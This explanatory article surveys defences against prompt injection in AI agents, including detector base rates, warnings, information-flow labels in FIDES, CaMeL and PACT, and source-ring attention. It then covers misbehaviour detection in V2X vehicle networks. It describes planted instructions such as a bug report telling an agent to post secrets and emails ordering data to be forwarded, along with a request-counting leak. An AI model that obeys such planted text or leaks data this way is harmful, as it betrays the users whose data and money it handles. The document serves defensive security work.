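| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 90 | 91% |

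When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more attacks. If one page in 10,000 is malicious, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be right in only 1% of its alarms, even if it caught every attack. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 49%.

Nobody knows what share of the pages that agents read contain such instructions. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be right. The rate for agents is probably higher, though, because attackers have good reason to choose pages that agents are likely to visit. Chen and colleagues' data come closer to real use. They began with about 603,000 pages that a classifier in Perplexity's product had flagged, along with other pages that matched phrase rules. Three language models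 then voted twice on each page, and 58,036 pages received at least four of the six votes. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been right, assuming that the votes were correct.

Information about the source can improve these odds by changing *p*. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates beyond the 100,000th. Job listings and shopping sites had relatively high rates even among some of the more popular domains, while banks and airlines had low ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 bank pages is malicious, as is one in 100 pages from little-known shops. With the detector above, an alarm on a bank page would be right about once in a thousand times, and an alarm on a shop page about half the time. It therefore makes sense to require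 a higher score before rejecting the bank's page. The agent design in *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter thresholds for less trusted sources, but the paper doesn't report how well this works. The approach is risky because a hijacked bank website would receive the least scrutiny.

A second detector can also help. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both detectors will flag 90% of malicious pages but only one harmless page in 10,000. About 47% of the pages flagged by both are malicious, even when only one page in 10,000 is malicious overall. The second detector examines only the pages that the first has flagged, so it can be slow and expensive. Google's search of the web archive worked this way, with phrase rules first, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. But real detectors don't make their mistakes independently, because the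 same suspicious phrase can fool both.

### Security articles and graded responses

Critics object that inspection rejects legitimate text, and it does so more often on some subjects than others. Most of Google's initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles that quoted attacks. An agent that rejects such pages is useless to anyone who wants to learn about prompt injection. A false alarm also becomes more likely as an agent reads more pages during a task. If its detector has a false positive rate of 1%, an agent that reads a dozen harmless pages has about an 11% chance of flagging at least one.

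Supporters reply that the software can respond to an alarm by removing just the suspicious part instead of refusing to answer. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini blocks its answer if every file or email involved contains malicious instructions. If only some do, it filters out the unsafe content and answers from the rest. It also replaces suspicious links in a summary with a note that it has removed them.

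Another option is to let the text through with a warning. Anthropic does this in the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent. A detector scans files, web pages and other results before the agent reads them, and if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, it adds a warning to treat the content as suspect. The agent can still read a security article that gets flagged. This approach depends on the agent heeding the warning, and Chen and colleagues found that models often follow instructions they can recognise as attacks. But the models in their study saw no warning while they worked, so the finding doesn't show that warnings fail.

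The software can also wait to intervene until the agent tries to do something risky. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that runs when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Asking too often would bring back the problem OpenAI raised about strict lists, because people who see far more false alarms than real ones will stop reading the requests.

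The operator should respond more strictly to an alarm when the agent could do more harm if the alarm were right. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being right, blocking the page is worthwhile only when a successful attack would harm the user more than about 99 times as much as the page would help them. For an agent that only summarises vacuum cleaner reviews, a warning is probably enough. If the agent can also read the user's email and send messages, an attack could do so much more harm that the operator should usually block the page, even though the alarm is almost certainly false.

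## The case for reading everything but limiting what untrusted text can cause

An operator who blocks a suspicious page also loses whatever was useful on it. A third strategy is to let the agent read the page but restrict what the page can make it do. The operator still records where each text came from, but uses the record to decide what the text may influence, not whether the agent may read it. An agent comparing vacuum cleaners could read every comment in the Reddit thread, but no comment could make it open the user's email or spend the user's money.

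Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish information that influences a decision from a source with authority to approve one. For instance, a staff directory can help an agent find the right address for a report, but nothing written in it can authorise the agent to send extra files there.

### Combining labels

An *integrity label* is a mark on a piece of data that records how far the operator trusts its source. The label stays with the data as software copies, combines and rewrites it, so the software needs a rule for mixtures. The usual rule comes from a 1977 report by K. J. Biba on integrity in computer systems. As Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, explains, it gives a result the lowest label among its inputs. If *i*(*x*) is the trust level of *x*, then

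*i*(result) = min(*i*(*x*₁), *i*(*x*₂), …, *i*(*x*ₙ))

A summary of two trusted manuals and one untrusted comment is therefore untrusted, and adding more manuals doesn't change that. The rule prevents an attacker from removing a label by having the agent paraphrase a text or pass it through another tool. A stricter form of integrity control would forbid trusted processes from reading untrusted data at all, which would amount to a whitelist.

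Software can apply the rule precisely to a spreadsheet, because the formula for a total lists the cells that went into it. With a language model, there is no reliable way to determine which parts of the input affected the output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the output gets the lowest label of anything in the input. A single Reddit comment makes everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted, including a request for a calendar reminder that has nothing to do with vacuum cleaners. The problem grows when agents pass work to one another, because each handover can lower a label but never raise it.

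One way around this is to use two models. The main model makes the decisions and reads only trusted text, while a second model with no access to tools reads everything else. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described this design in 2023 (*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*), and both of the best-known systems for tracking labels use a version of it.

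### FIDES and the meeting request

One of these systems is FIDES, which a team at Microsoft introduced in 2025. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a user who asks an agent to read the last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. Code around each tool labels the data that the tool returns, field by field. The time an email arrived can count as trusted, because the mail system recorded it, but the body is untrusted, because the sender wrote it. The user's request and the developer's instructions count as trusted.
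2. FIDES stores the untrusted fields in its own memory and shows the main model only a name for each one, such as "#read_emails_0". The main model's input therefore stays trusted.
3. The main model asks the second model whether the stored emails contain a meeting request. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no. A planted instruction can cause a wrong answer, but it can't get a sentence through to the main model.
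4. If the answer is yes, the main model has the second model extract the date, time and participants into another stored field. It then asks the calendar tool to create an event from that field.
5. Before the calendar tool runs, FIDES compares the labels on the request with the operator's policy. The policy might allow an important action only if the decision to take it came from trusted text.

FIDES also labels data with a list of who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that draws on both. A policy can use these lists to stop the agent from sending a document to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

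Strictly speaking, the "yes" in step 3 is untrusted because it depends on the emails. The operator has to make an exception for it, which Costa and colleagues justify by how little information such an answer can carry. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight at most three, which is too little to hold an instruction. A yes or no can still do harm if the question is whether to make a payment.

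Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted instructions for each setting. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and left out the restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never with the policies on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three failures for FIDES, which the researchers reclassified after checking them by hand. They did not count an attack as successful if it changed the text of an answer but not what the agent did.

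This security was expensive. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

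Hiding untrusted text in stored fields let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies had blocked, but FIDES still completed only about three-fifths as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Some of the losses were deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of stored fields or called tools it didn't need. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so today's models would probably fail fewer tasks because of such mistakes.

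Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's documentation works through an attack on an agent that handles bug reports on GitHub. A stranger files a report containing a line that tells the agent to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a reply. If the agent obeys and opens the file, the contents carry the label "private". The posting tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the reply or asks a person to approve it, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

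The defence depends on developers labelling their tools correctly. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as untrusted and public. This protects against hostile instructions but not against leaks, so forgetting to label a password file would let the passwords out. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but attackers can sometimes write them.

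Labels also have to persist when an agent saves its work. *Flowsh* (2026) extends them to files and to the commands that agents give an operating system. It holds back an agent's changes to files until they have passed the policy. It also keeps a label on each file, so an agent can't turn untrusted text into trusted text by saving it and reopening it later.

### CaMeL and the plan written in advance

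In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (April 2025) complained of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection since 2022 and singled out CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, as an exception. CaMeL's main model writes the whole plan before any model reads untrusted text, whereas FIDES lets the main model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

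Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the landlord's latest email and send the summary to the user's partner. The design, as the follow-up paper *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, would handle the request like this:

1. The main model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which fetches the email, has the second model summarise it, and sends the summary to the partner's address.
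2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The second model reads the email and returns a summary, but it has no tools of its own.
3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may see it, and the tags pass to anything the program computes from that value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the tags. It can block the call or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

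If the landlord's email contains a hidden order to forward the user's bank statements, the order can affect the wording of the summary but can't add a step to the program.

A fixed plan works badly for some tasks. For instance, an agent can't plan the jobs on a shared to-do list until it has read them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. They also warn that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

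Later tests on other models found lower completion rates. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which covers three of AgentDojo's four settings, CaMeL completed between 26% and 53% of tasks across five models. At most 1.8% of attacks succeeded, whether they came from AgentDojo's fixed set or were generated by AutoDojo. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 58.6% to zero, but also cut task completion from 66.7% to 26.3%. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* accepts this kind of trade-off and recommends agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks.

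Neither system stops every leak. Tallam and Miller describe a program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. None of the requests contains the number, but anyone who can see the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests. FIDES has the same gap, because it tracks the data that goes into each tool call but not what an observer could infer from the sequence of calls.

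### Who chose the payee?

Many useful actions combine trusted and untrusted information. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the invoice that Harlow Plumbing emailed this morning. The email gives an amount, £480, and a bank account. The agent has to take the amount from the email because the user didn't mention one. If it takes the account number from the email too, anyone who can write a convincing invoice can collect the money. A rule that can only accept or reject the whole payment will either block honest invoices or pay fraudulent ones.

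Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, propose a system, PACT, that checks each *argument* separately. An argument is a value that the agent passes to a tool, such as the payee or the amount. PACT gives every argument a role. A "target" determines where something goes, for example, while "content" is merely what the tool sends. It also ranks sources in four levels, from trusted constants at the top through the user and tool outputs to external text at the bottom. For each value *v*, it records the set of sources *O*(*v*) that contributed to it and a trust level *τ*(*v*). When the agent combines two values, the sources add up and the lower trust level wins. The tool may run only if every argument satisfies

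*τ*(*v*) ≥ *τ*(min) and *O*(*v*) ∩ *F* = ∅

where *τ*(min) is the lowest trust level that the role permits and *F* is a list of forbidden sources. For the plumber's invoice, the operator could set these rules:

| Argument | Where the agent got the value | Lowest level allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee's account | Approved supplier record | User | Allow |
| Payee's account | The email | User | Block |
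| Amount | The email | External text | Allow |

The operator has to mark the supplier record as trusted, and the agent has to look up the name that the user gave. If the agent looked up a name from the email instead, the sender would have chosen the record, and under the combination rule the account number would get the email's label. These rules also do not protect the amount. A dishonest plumber can write £4,800 instead of £480, and the payment will go through unless the operator also sets a limit or compares the invoice with an order.

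Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios in which they supplied the correct labels themselves. It stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate action. In a related test, PACT was just as secure when it treated each tool call as a single unit, but it completed only 8.3% of the legitimate work, compared with 100% when it considered each argument's role separately.

In practice, software has to infer the labels, and it makes mistakes. On 20 real tools, PACT's software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4%. On AgentDojo, agents using PACT completed 19–46% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 11–31% with CaMeL and 21–61% with no defence.

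The AgentDojo results are less informative about security because the undefended models already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks. PACT stopped at least 26 on every model. FIDES did no better than no defence, which is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' results. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as judging whole tool calls, but Costa and colleagues had already described a policy that requires a trusted recipient and allows an untrusted message. The most likely explanation is that Fan and colleagues tested a version of FIDES with different policies.

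### Labels inside the model

All these systems put the labels in software around the model, so the model itself still can't distinguish text by who wrote it. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) changes the model instead. The surrounding software gives each token a number, its *ring*, according to its source. Ring 0 is for the developer's instructions, ring 1 for the model's own earlier output, ring 2 for the user and other permitted text, and ring 3 for untrusted text. An attacker can imitate the developer's wording but can't change the ring, because the ring isn't part of the text.

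The model uses the rings in two places. It adds a learned pattern for each ring to the list of numbers that represents a token. It also uses them in *attention*, the step in which a model decides how much weight to give each earlier token. When token *i* looks back at token *j*, the score is

*a*(*i*, *j*) = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first term is standard, and its **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. The new term, *B*, depends only on the two tokens' rings. Before the final round of training, *B* is zero for most pairs, but it is a large negative number, −*δ*, when a token from the model or the user attends to a token in ring 3. A token's weight is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so subtracting *δ* multiplies the weight by *e*^(−*δ*). If *δ* were 5, an untrusted token would have less than 1% of its usual weight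 relative to the others.

In tests on Meta's Llama 3 8B, planted instructions originally succeeded 32.5% of the time on attacks similar to those in the training data, and 17–24% of the time on three unfamiliar sets. With the rings, the rates fell to about 0.7% on the familiar attacks and 0.03% or less on the unfamiliar ones. The same training without the rings worked almost as well on the familiar attacks but let through between 0.3% and 8.6% of the unfamiliar ones. Setting *B* to zero in the finished model let 68–90% of the unfamiliar attacks succeed, so most of the protection came from that term. Two kinds of attack that the researchers optimised with full access to the model's internal numbers succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time, compared with about 50% against the original model.

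These results are less useful for an agent than they look. In the training examples with attacks, ring 3 contained only the planted instruction, and the document around it was in ring 2. When software fetches a web page, nothing marks the sentence a stranger planted. The software can put the whole page in ring 3, but then the model largely ignores the page, including any facts the user wanted, as Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge. That would turn the scheme into a source whitelist inside the model. The paper's usefulness tests didn't measure this loss, because they used 805 general requests instead of tasks that depend on retrieved pages. On those requests, a judge preferred the modified Llama's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, close to a tie.

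### What a source may do and what it may say

If a Reddit comment falsely says that the first vacuum cleaner overheats, a label can stop the comment from making the agent buy the second machine. But if the agent repeats the claim in its comparison, the user may buy the second machine anyway.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in FIDES. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of recent emails, a hostile email can make the second model produce an empty summary, which FIDES will then send to the right person. The operator could require the summary itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside email. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer. A document might contain a line asking the reader to forward it to an outside address, and the agent might copy that line into a summary for a person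 who then forwards the document.

Some tasks require an agent to choose an action based on untrusted statements. If a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed vacuum cleaner, it has to choose one based on the reviews. This gives every reviewer some influence over the purchase, and a policy that ruled out that influence would make the task impossible. The operator can limit the damage by setting a maximum price and a list of acceptable machines, so that false reviews can at worst lead the agent to buy a poorer machine on the list. Louck and colleagues' false package description also worked by influencing a choice that the agent was supposed to make.

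Shkolnikov's scheme handles actions and answers separately, without changing the model. It ranks the operator's instructions first, then the user's request, then retrieved documents, then web pages and tool results. Ordinary software takes the task from the highest-ranked source and permits an action only if the request for it came from a sufficiently trusted source. Shkolnikov proved that lower-ranked text can't change the task or authorise an action, by checking all 8,729 combinations of labels up to a certain size and then extending the result to larger ones. The proof assumes that the software has put every text in the right category.

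There is no such proof for the answer, so Shkolnikov tries to make it more reliable in two steps. First, the model rewrites each lower-ranked text as plain statements, leaving out any commands. Then it answers the request from the rewritten texts. The software marks each text with its rank and a random code, so an attacker can't convincingly imitate a higher-ranked text. In one example, the operator tells the model to summarise information about the Sydney Opera House and mention guided tours. A web page includes both the fact that tours run in several languages and an order to print "ACCESS GRANTED". The final answer leaves out the order and introduces the fact with the words "According to a web source".

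With Google's Gemma 4 26B, the scheme raised the share of planted instructions that failed from 27% to 94%, while the quality of answers to ordinary requests fell by about 4%. An attacking model that rewrote its attacks to get past the defence succeeded in 13% of 30 scenarios. None of the attacks triggered an unauthorised action, but some changed the answer. In one case, the defended model wrote a haiku instead of the summary the operator wanted of the relationship between two characters.

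Supporters have two replies to the problem of false statements. One is *attribution*, naming the source of a claim so that the reader can judge it. In Shkolnikov's tests, the scheme correctly attributed facts from the web in 23 of 25 cases. The unprotected model never did, but it had received all the text in one block with no sources marked. In the vacuum cleaner case, the agent could write that one anonymous commenter reports overheating and that the manufacturer's manual doesn't mention it. This is more honest than repeating the claim as fact or leaving it out. Attribution helps only if the user notices it and has some idea how much an anonymous comment is worth.

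The other reply is to give more weight to better sources. When a document and a web page disagreed, Shkolnikov's scheme followed the higher-ranked source in all 40 cases, compared with about half for the unprotected model. Ranking helps much less when no trusted source contradicts the lie. The scheme resisted 82% of invented facts, compared with 67% for the unprotected model, but the sample was too small to show a real difference. A strict ranking can also favour the wrong source. If the manual states the battery is safe and dozens of owners report fires, an agent that always prefers the manual will suppress a warning the user needs.

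An agent could avoid that mistake by adding up the evidence. Suppose a safety regulator is right 95% of the time and a typical commenter 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. A source that is right with probability *p* then shifts the log odds by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 2.94 for the regulator and 0.41 for a commenter. Eight commenters who agree with one another would outweigh the regulator. That seems reasonable if they are eight real owners, but one person can register eight accounts in a few minutes, and an agent that sees only the label "Reddit" can't tell the two cases apart.

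## Does a valid signature make a message safe? Evidence from connected vehicles

A car that receives eight radio warnings about ice has to determine whether they came from eight cars or from one car using eight names. *V2X*, short for vehicle-to-everything, means radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. Its designers planned to give every sender a certificate, and researchers have spent nearly two decades studying what those certificates don't prove.

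### What a car broadcasts

In the US design, each car sends a *basic safety message* up to ten times a second, giving the time and the car's position, speed, heading and brake status. Cars within a few hundred metres can use it to warn their drivers, for instance that a car hidden behind a lorry has braked hard. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that such systems could cut crashes involving unimpaired drivers by 80%. The US Department of Transportation proposed in January 2017 to require the equipment in light vehicles, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

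The receiving car checks a message roughly as follows:

1. It reads the sender's certificate, which contains a public key, and checks that a recognised authority signed it. That authority may hold a certificate from a higher one, so the car follows the chain up to a *root* authority whose certificate it has stored since it was set up.
2. It looks for the certificate on a list of revoked ones. *Revocation* means withdrawing trust from a certificate before it expires.
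3. It uses the public key to verify the signature on the message, and checks the time so that an attacker can't replay an old recording.
4. If everything is in order, the safety software decides whether to warn the driver.

Someone with a radio but no certificate fails at the first step. A *public key infrastructure*, or PKI, consists of the authorities, rules and software that issue, check and revoke certificates. Brecht and colleagues describe the Security Credential Management System, the PKI that carmakers designed for the United States with government support.

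### Three hundred billion certificates a year

If a car used the same certificate all year, anyone with a few roadside receivers could track it around town. The US system therefore issues *pseudonym certificates*, which contain no name or other real-world identifier, and the car switches between them every few minutes.

In an early trial, each certificate was valid for a different five-minute period. A car would need 105,120 certificates a year (12 × 24 × 365), and over 300,000 to last three years without a connection, which would take up too much of the expensive storage that carmakers use. More than 95% of the certificates would also expire unused, because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day.

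The later design gives each car at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week. For 300 million vehicles, that comes to

20 × 52 × 300 million = 312 billion certificates a year,

or about 300 billion, as Brecht and colleagues put it. The largest PKI they knew of, which serves payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion a year.

But this arrangement also lets one compromised car pose as 20 cars at once, which researchers call a *Sybil attack*. An attacker parked by the road could fake a traffic jam by broadcasting messages from cars that don't exist. Certificates valid in separate five-minute slots would have limited the attacker to one identity at a time. Some European researchers have proposed issuing certificates on demand instead, with tighter limits on when each is valid, but this requires cars to connect more often.

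A car with a patchy connection would also struggle to generate and upload thousands of public keys, so the designers derived them all from one. The car picks a secret number *a* and sends the public key *A* = *aG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Today's computers can't feasibly work out *a* from *A* and *G*. The car also sends a function *f* that gives a different number for each certificate *i*, which lets the system compute a new public key, *A* + *f*(*i*)*G*, for each one. Only the car can compute the matching private key, *a* + *f*(*i*), because nobody else knows *a*.

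### Who knows which car is which

Pseudonyms protect drivers from eavesdroppers, but a single organisation that issued them could still track every driver. The US design prevents this by dividing the work of issuing them among separate organisations.

| Organisation | What it does | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | Forwards requests under its own network address | The contents of the requests |
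| Registration authority | Checks that the car is entitled to certificates, then splits and shuffles the requests | The finished certificates, or where the car is |
| Pseudonym authority | Signs the certificates | Which car receives them, or which ones belong together |
| Two linkage authorities | Each supplies half of a code used for revocation | The other half |
| Misbehaviour authority | Collects complaints and decides whom to revoke | The route of the car that complained |

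A car joins the system through *enrolment*, when the manufacturer installs the root certificates and a long-term enrolment certificate in a secure setting. Brecht and colleagues compare the enrolment certificate to a passport. The car shows it to the registration authority whenever it needs pseudonyms, but never broadcasts it to other cars. At least two of the organisations would have to collude to learn much about a car's movements.

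The separation makes revocation harder, since nobody has a list of one car's certificates. A car with a three-year supply holds at least 20 × 52 × 3 = 3,120 of them, too many to list individually for every revoked car. The linkage authorities solve both problems. Each picks a random secret for the car, *s*(0), and computes a new one every week by hashing the last:

*s*(*i*) = *H*(ID ‖ *s*(*i* − 1))

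Here *H* is a hash function and ID identifies the linkage authority. Each authority uses the week's secret to derive a code for each of that week's certificates. The pseudonym authority merges the two codes into one number and puts it in the certificate. To revoke a car from week *i* onwards, the misbehaviour authority publishes the two secrets for that week. Every other car can then hash them forward and recognise all the revoked car's later certificates. Nobody can reverse the hash, so the car's earlier journeys stay private.

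Brecht and colleagues expected every car to have room for a list of at least 10,000 revoked vehicles, which takes about 400 kilobytes. In a fleet of 300 million, that is one vehicle in 30,000. If the authorities had to revoke 1% of the fleet, the list would have three million entries, and each car would have to keep only the most relevant ones, such as those for nearby vehicles.

These procedures begin only after someone has noticed a problem. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position three metres to the left of where it really is. Oncoming cars receive collision alerts, detect that something is wrong and send the suspicious messages to the misbehaviour authority. That authority can ask a linkage authority whether two suspicious certificates belong to the same car, and gets a yes or no. The design has no way to undo a revocation, so the owner of a revoked car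 can't appeal to have the entry deleted and has to put the car through the secure set-up again. Brecht and colleagues left the problem of recognising misbehaviour to other projects.

### Signed falsehoods

Certificates keep outsiders off the network but do little against *insiders*, which are attackers or faulty devices with valid credentials. Van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* that insiders are hard to avoid because cars last a long time and their owners have physical access to them. An attacker can buy an old car or a scrapped radio unit and try to copy its private key.

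A manufacturer can put the key in a tamper-resistant chip that signs messages without ever releasing the key. This prevents an attacker from copying the key, but the chip can't check whether a message is true. An attacker who changes the software that writes the messages can therefore get false ones signed. An attacker who can't change the software can feed it false sensor readings over the car's internal wiring. Putting all the car's software on trusted hardware would close some of these gaps, but it would cost more and make updates slower.

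Many false messages come from faults rather than attacks. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an industry association, mentions satellite positioning that fails in a tunnel and cameras that miss objects in poor light. A car with either fault is authentic and its messages arrive intact, but their contents are wrong.

How much harm this does depends on what the receiving car is allowed to do. In an unpublished risk assessment, the US designers assumed that V2X would only warn drivers, not control the car or manage traffic. On that assumption, even an attacker who broke into the certificate system could not make crashes more likely than they would be without V2X. The designers found that the main danger was that drivers annoyed by too many false warnings would switch the system off, since V2X is of little use unless most cars take part.

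The assumption fails once the cars themselves act on the messages. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe a convoy in which each car follows the next at a reduced distance, relying on radio reports to brake in time. A false report that one car is braking could make the others brake at once and collide. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) gives a simpler example of an automated car that brakes for a vehicle that isn't there. The signature is still valid, but the same lie now has worse consequences. Similarly, a false message can do more harm once a reading assistant has permission to send money.

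### Trusting the report instead of the reporter

V2X researchers have also debated whether to rely on source lists or content inspection. *On Data-Centric Trust Establishment in Ephemeral Ad Hoc Networks* (Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues, 2008) argued that a receiver should assign trust mainly to the data, rather than simply trusting the data as much as it trusts the sender. Two cars may meet only once, so neither has time to build a reputation. A sender's reliability also varies with the subject. A police car may deserve more trust than a private car in general, but a private car on a bridge is a better source on ice there than a police car two kilometres away.

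Their method gives each report a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on whether the authorities have revoked the sender, what type of vehicle it is, how reliable that type is for this kind of event, and how close it was to the event in time and place. The receiver then combines the weighted reports. Authentication remains one of the inputs, and Raya and colleagues say they don't want to replace it.

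Suppose three cars on a bridge report ice, each with a weight of 0.8, and two cars further away report a dry road, each with a weight of 0.6. *Weighted voting* adds up the weights on each side and divides by the number of reports, which gives 0.48 for ice and 0.24 for a dry road. *Bayesian inference* treats each weight as the probability that the report is right, and multiplies the odds of ice by

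(0.8 / 0.2)³ × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 28.

If ice and a dry road were equally likely beforehand, the probability of ice is now 97%. If ice occurs on that bridge only one day in a thousand, the same reports raise the probability to only 3%. The receiver therefore needs a good estimate of how common the event is. Raya and colleagues found that this estimate matters most when there are few reports.

A low weight can mean that a report is probably false or that the receiver knows little about it. In Bayesian inference, it always means the first. Ten reports of ice with a weight of 0.2 each multiply the odds of ice by (0.2 / 0.8)¹⁰, or about one in a million, so together they become near-proof of a dry road. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, another way to combine evidence, lets a report support ice with a strength of 0.2 and leave the remaining 0.8 uncommitted. Ten such reports give a belief in ice of 1 − 0.8¹⁰,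 or 89%. That result is sensible if the ten cars are merely unfamiliar to the receiver, but dangerous if one liar controls them all.

Raya and colleagues simulated these methods with up to 50 reports, with all the attackers telling the same lie. Bayesian inference resisted the attackers best when honest reports had higher weights than false ones. Weighted voting did best when false reports had higher weights, as they might if the attackers were closer to the scene. Dempster–Shafer theory did best when all the weights were low. A receiver that believed only the most trusted report was the easiest to mislead, because one well-placed attacker was enough.

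All the methods that add up reports need them to come from different cars. In one simulation, a car approaching an icy stretch of motorway heard from an average of 17 vehicles on it. Under the US certificate design, a single attacker with 20 valid certificates could outnumber them. Data-centric trust thus depends on a source check that the designers deliberately weakened to protect privacy.

### Testing claims against physics

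A receiver can also check whether a message could be true. Van der Heijden and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. A *plausibility check* compares a sender's messages with a model of how vehicles move. If a car reports a speed of 20 metres per second, its next message a tenth of a second later should place it about two metres further on. A jump of 30 metres means something is wrong. A *consistency check* compares messages from different senders. If a dozen cars in a lane report driving at motorway speed, a message that the lane is blocked is suspect.

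Plausibility checks are quick, and they work even if every other car nearby is sending false data, because they test each message against the laws of motion and not against other cars' reports. Their weakness is that the limits have to allow accurate reports of unusual driving. If the software rejects every speed above the legal limit, it ignores speeding drivers, who are among the most important to detect. If it accepts any speed that a car can reach, an attacker can report a false speed just below that maximum.

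Consistency checks can catch a lie that is physically possible, but they usually assume that most nearby senders are honest. If several attackers surround a car, the check may reject the one honest message because it disagrees with the rest. The attackers do need to have radios near the car. Researchers generally assume that attackers can't be everywhere, send signals faster than light, or choose which messages each car hears.

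Medam suggests checking messages against the receiving car's own cameras, radar and laser scanner. An attacker would find it much harder to fool these sensors and the radio at the same time. But this works best for objects in view, and much of V2X's value comes from warning about things the driver and the sensors can't yet see.

Privacy protections also make messages harder to check. To judge whether a car's movement makes sense, the receiver has to know which messages came from the same car, and cars change pseudonyms to make that difficult. The receiver can often guess from position and speed, since a car that vanishes under one pseudonym and reappears a metre away under another is probably the same car. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that a receiver that could never link two messages could do little more than reject absurd values, such as a speed of 500 metres per second.

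### A detector with 99.81% accuracy

Researchers now train neural networks to make these checks, and their published results look excellent. *VeMisNet* (2025) describes a network that classifies sequences of ten time steps as honest driving or as one of a range of attacks, such as false positions, false speeds and floods of messages. The data came from simulated traffic in Luxembourg. In the main test, on a set of 500,000 samples, the network was 99.81% accurate. It missed 0.19% of attacks and raised false alarms in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

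Much of this success came from clues about how cars communicate, such as the gap between messages and the number of senders nearby. With only position, speed, acceleration and heading, the network was at most 81.4% accurate and missed some attacks completely. When the researchers added artificial examples of the rarer attacks to the training data, the network caught more of them, but the share of honest samples it recognised as honest fell from over 99% to 22%. The paper calls this an acceptable trade because missing an attack is worse than a false alarm, but it's hard to see how a car could use a detector that flags more than three-quarters of honest traffic.

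There are other reasons to expect worse results on a real road. The researchers divided the data once, by sequence, so sequences from the same car could appear in both the training set and the test set. About two-fifths of the samples were attacks, a far higher share than is likely on an ordinary street. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the network on real traffic or against attackers who change their behaviour to avoid detection.

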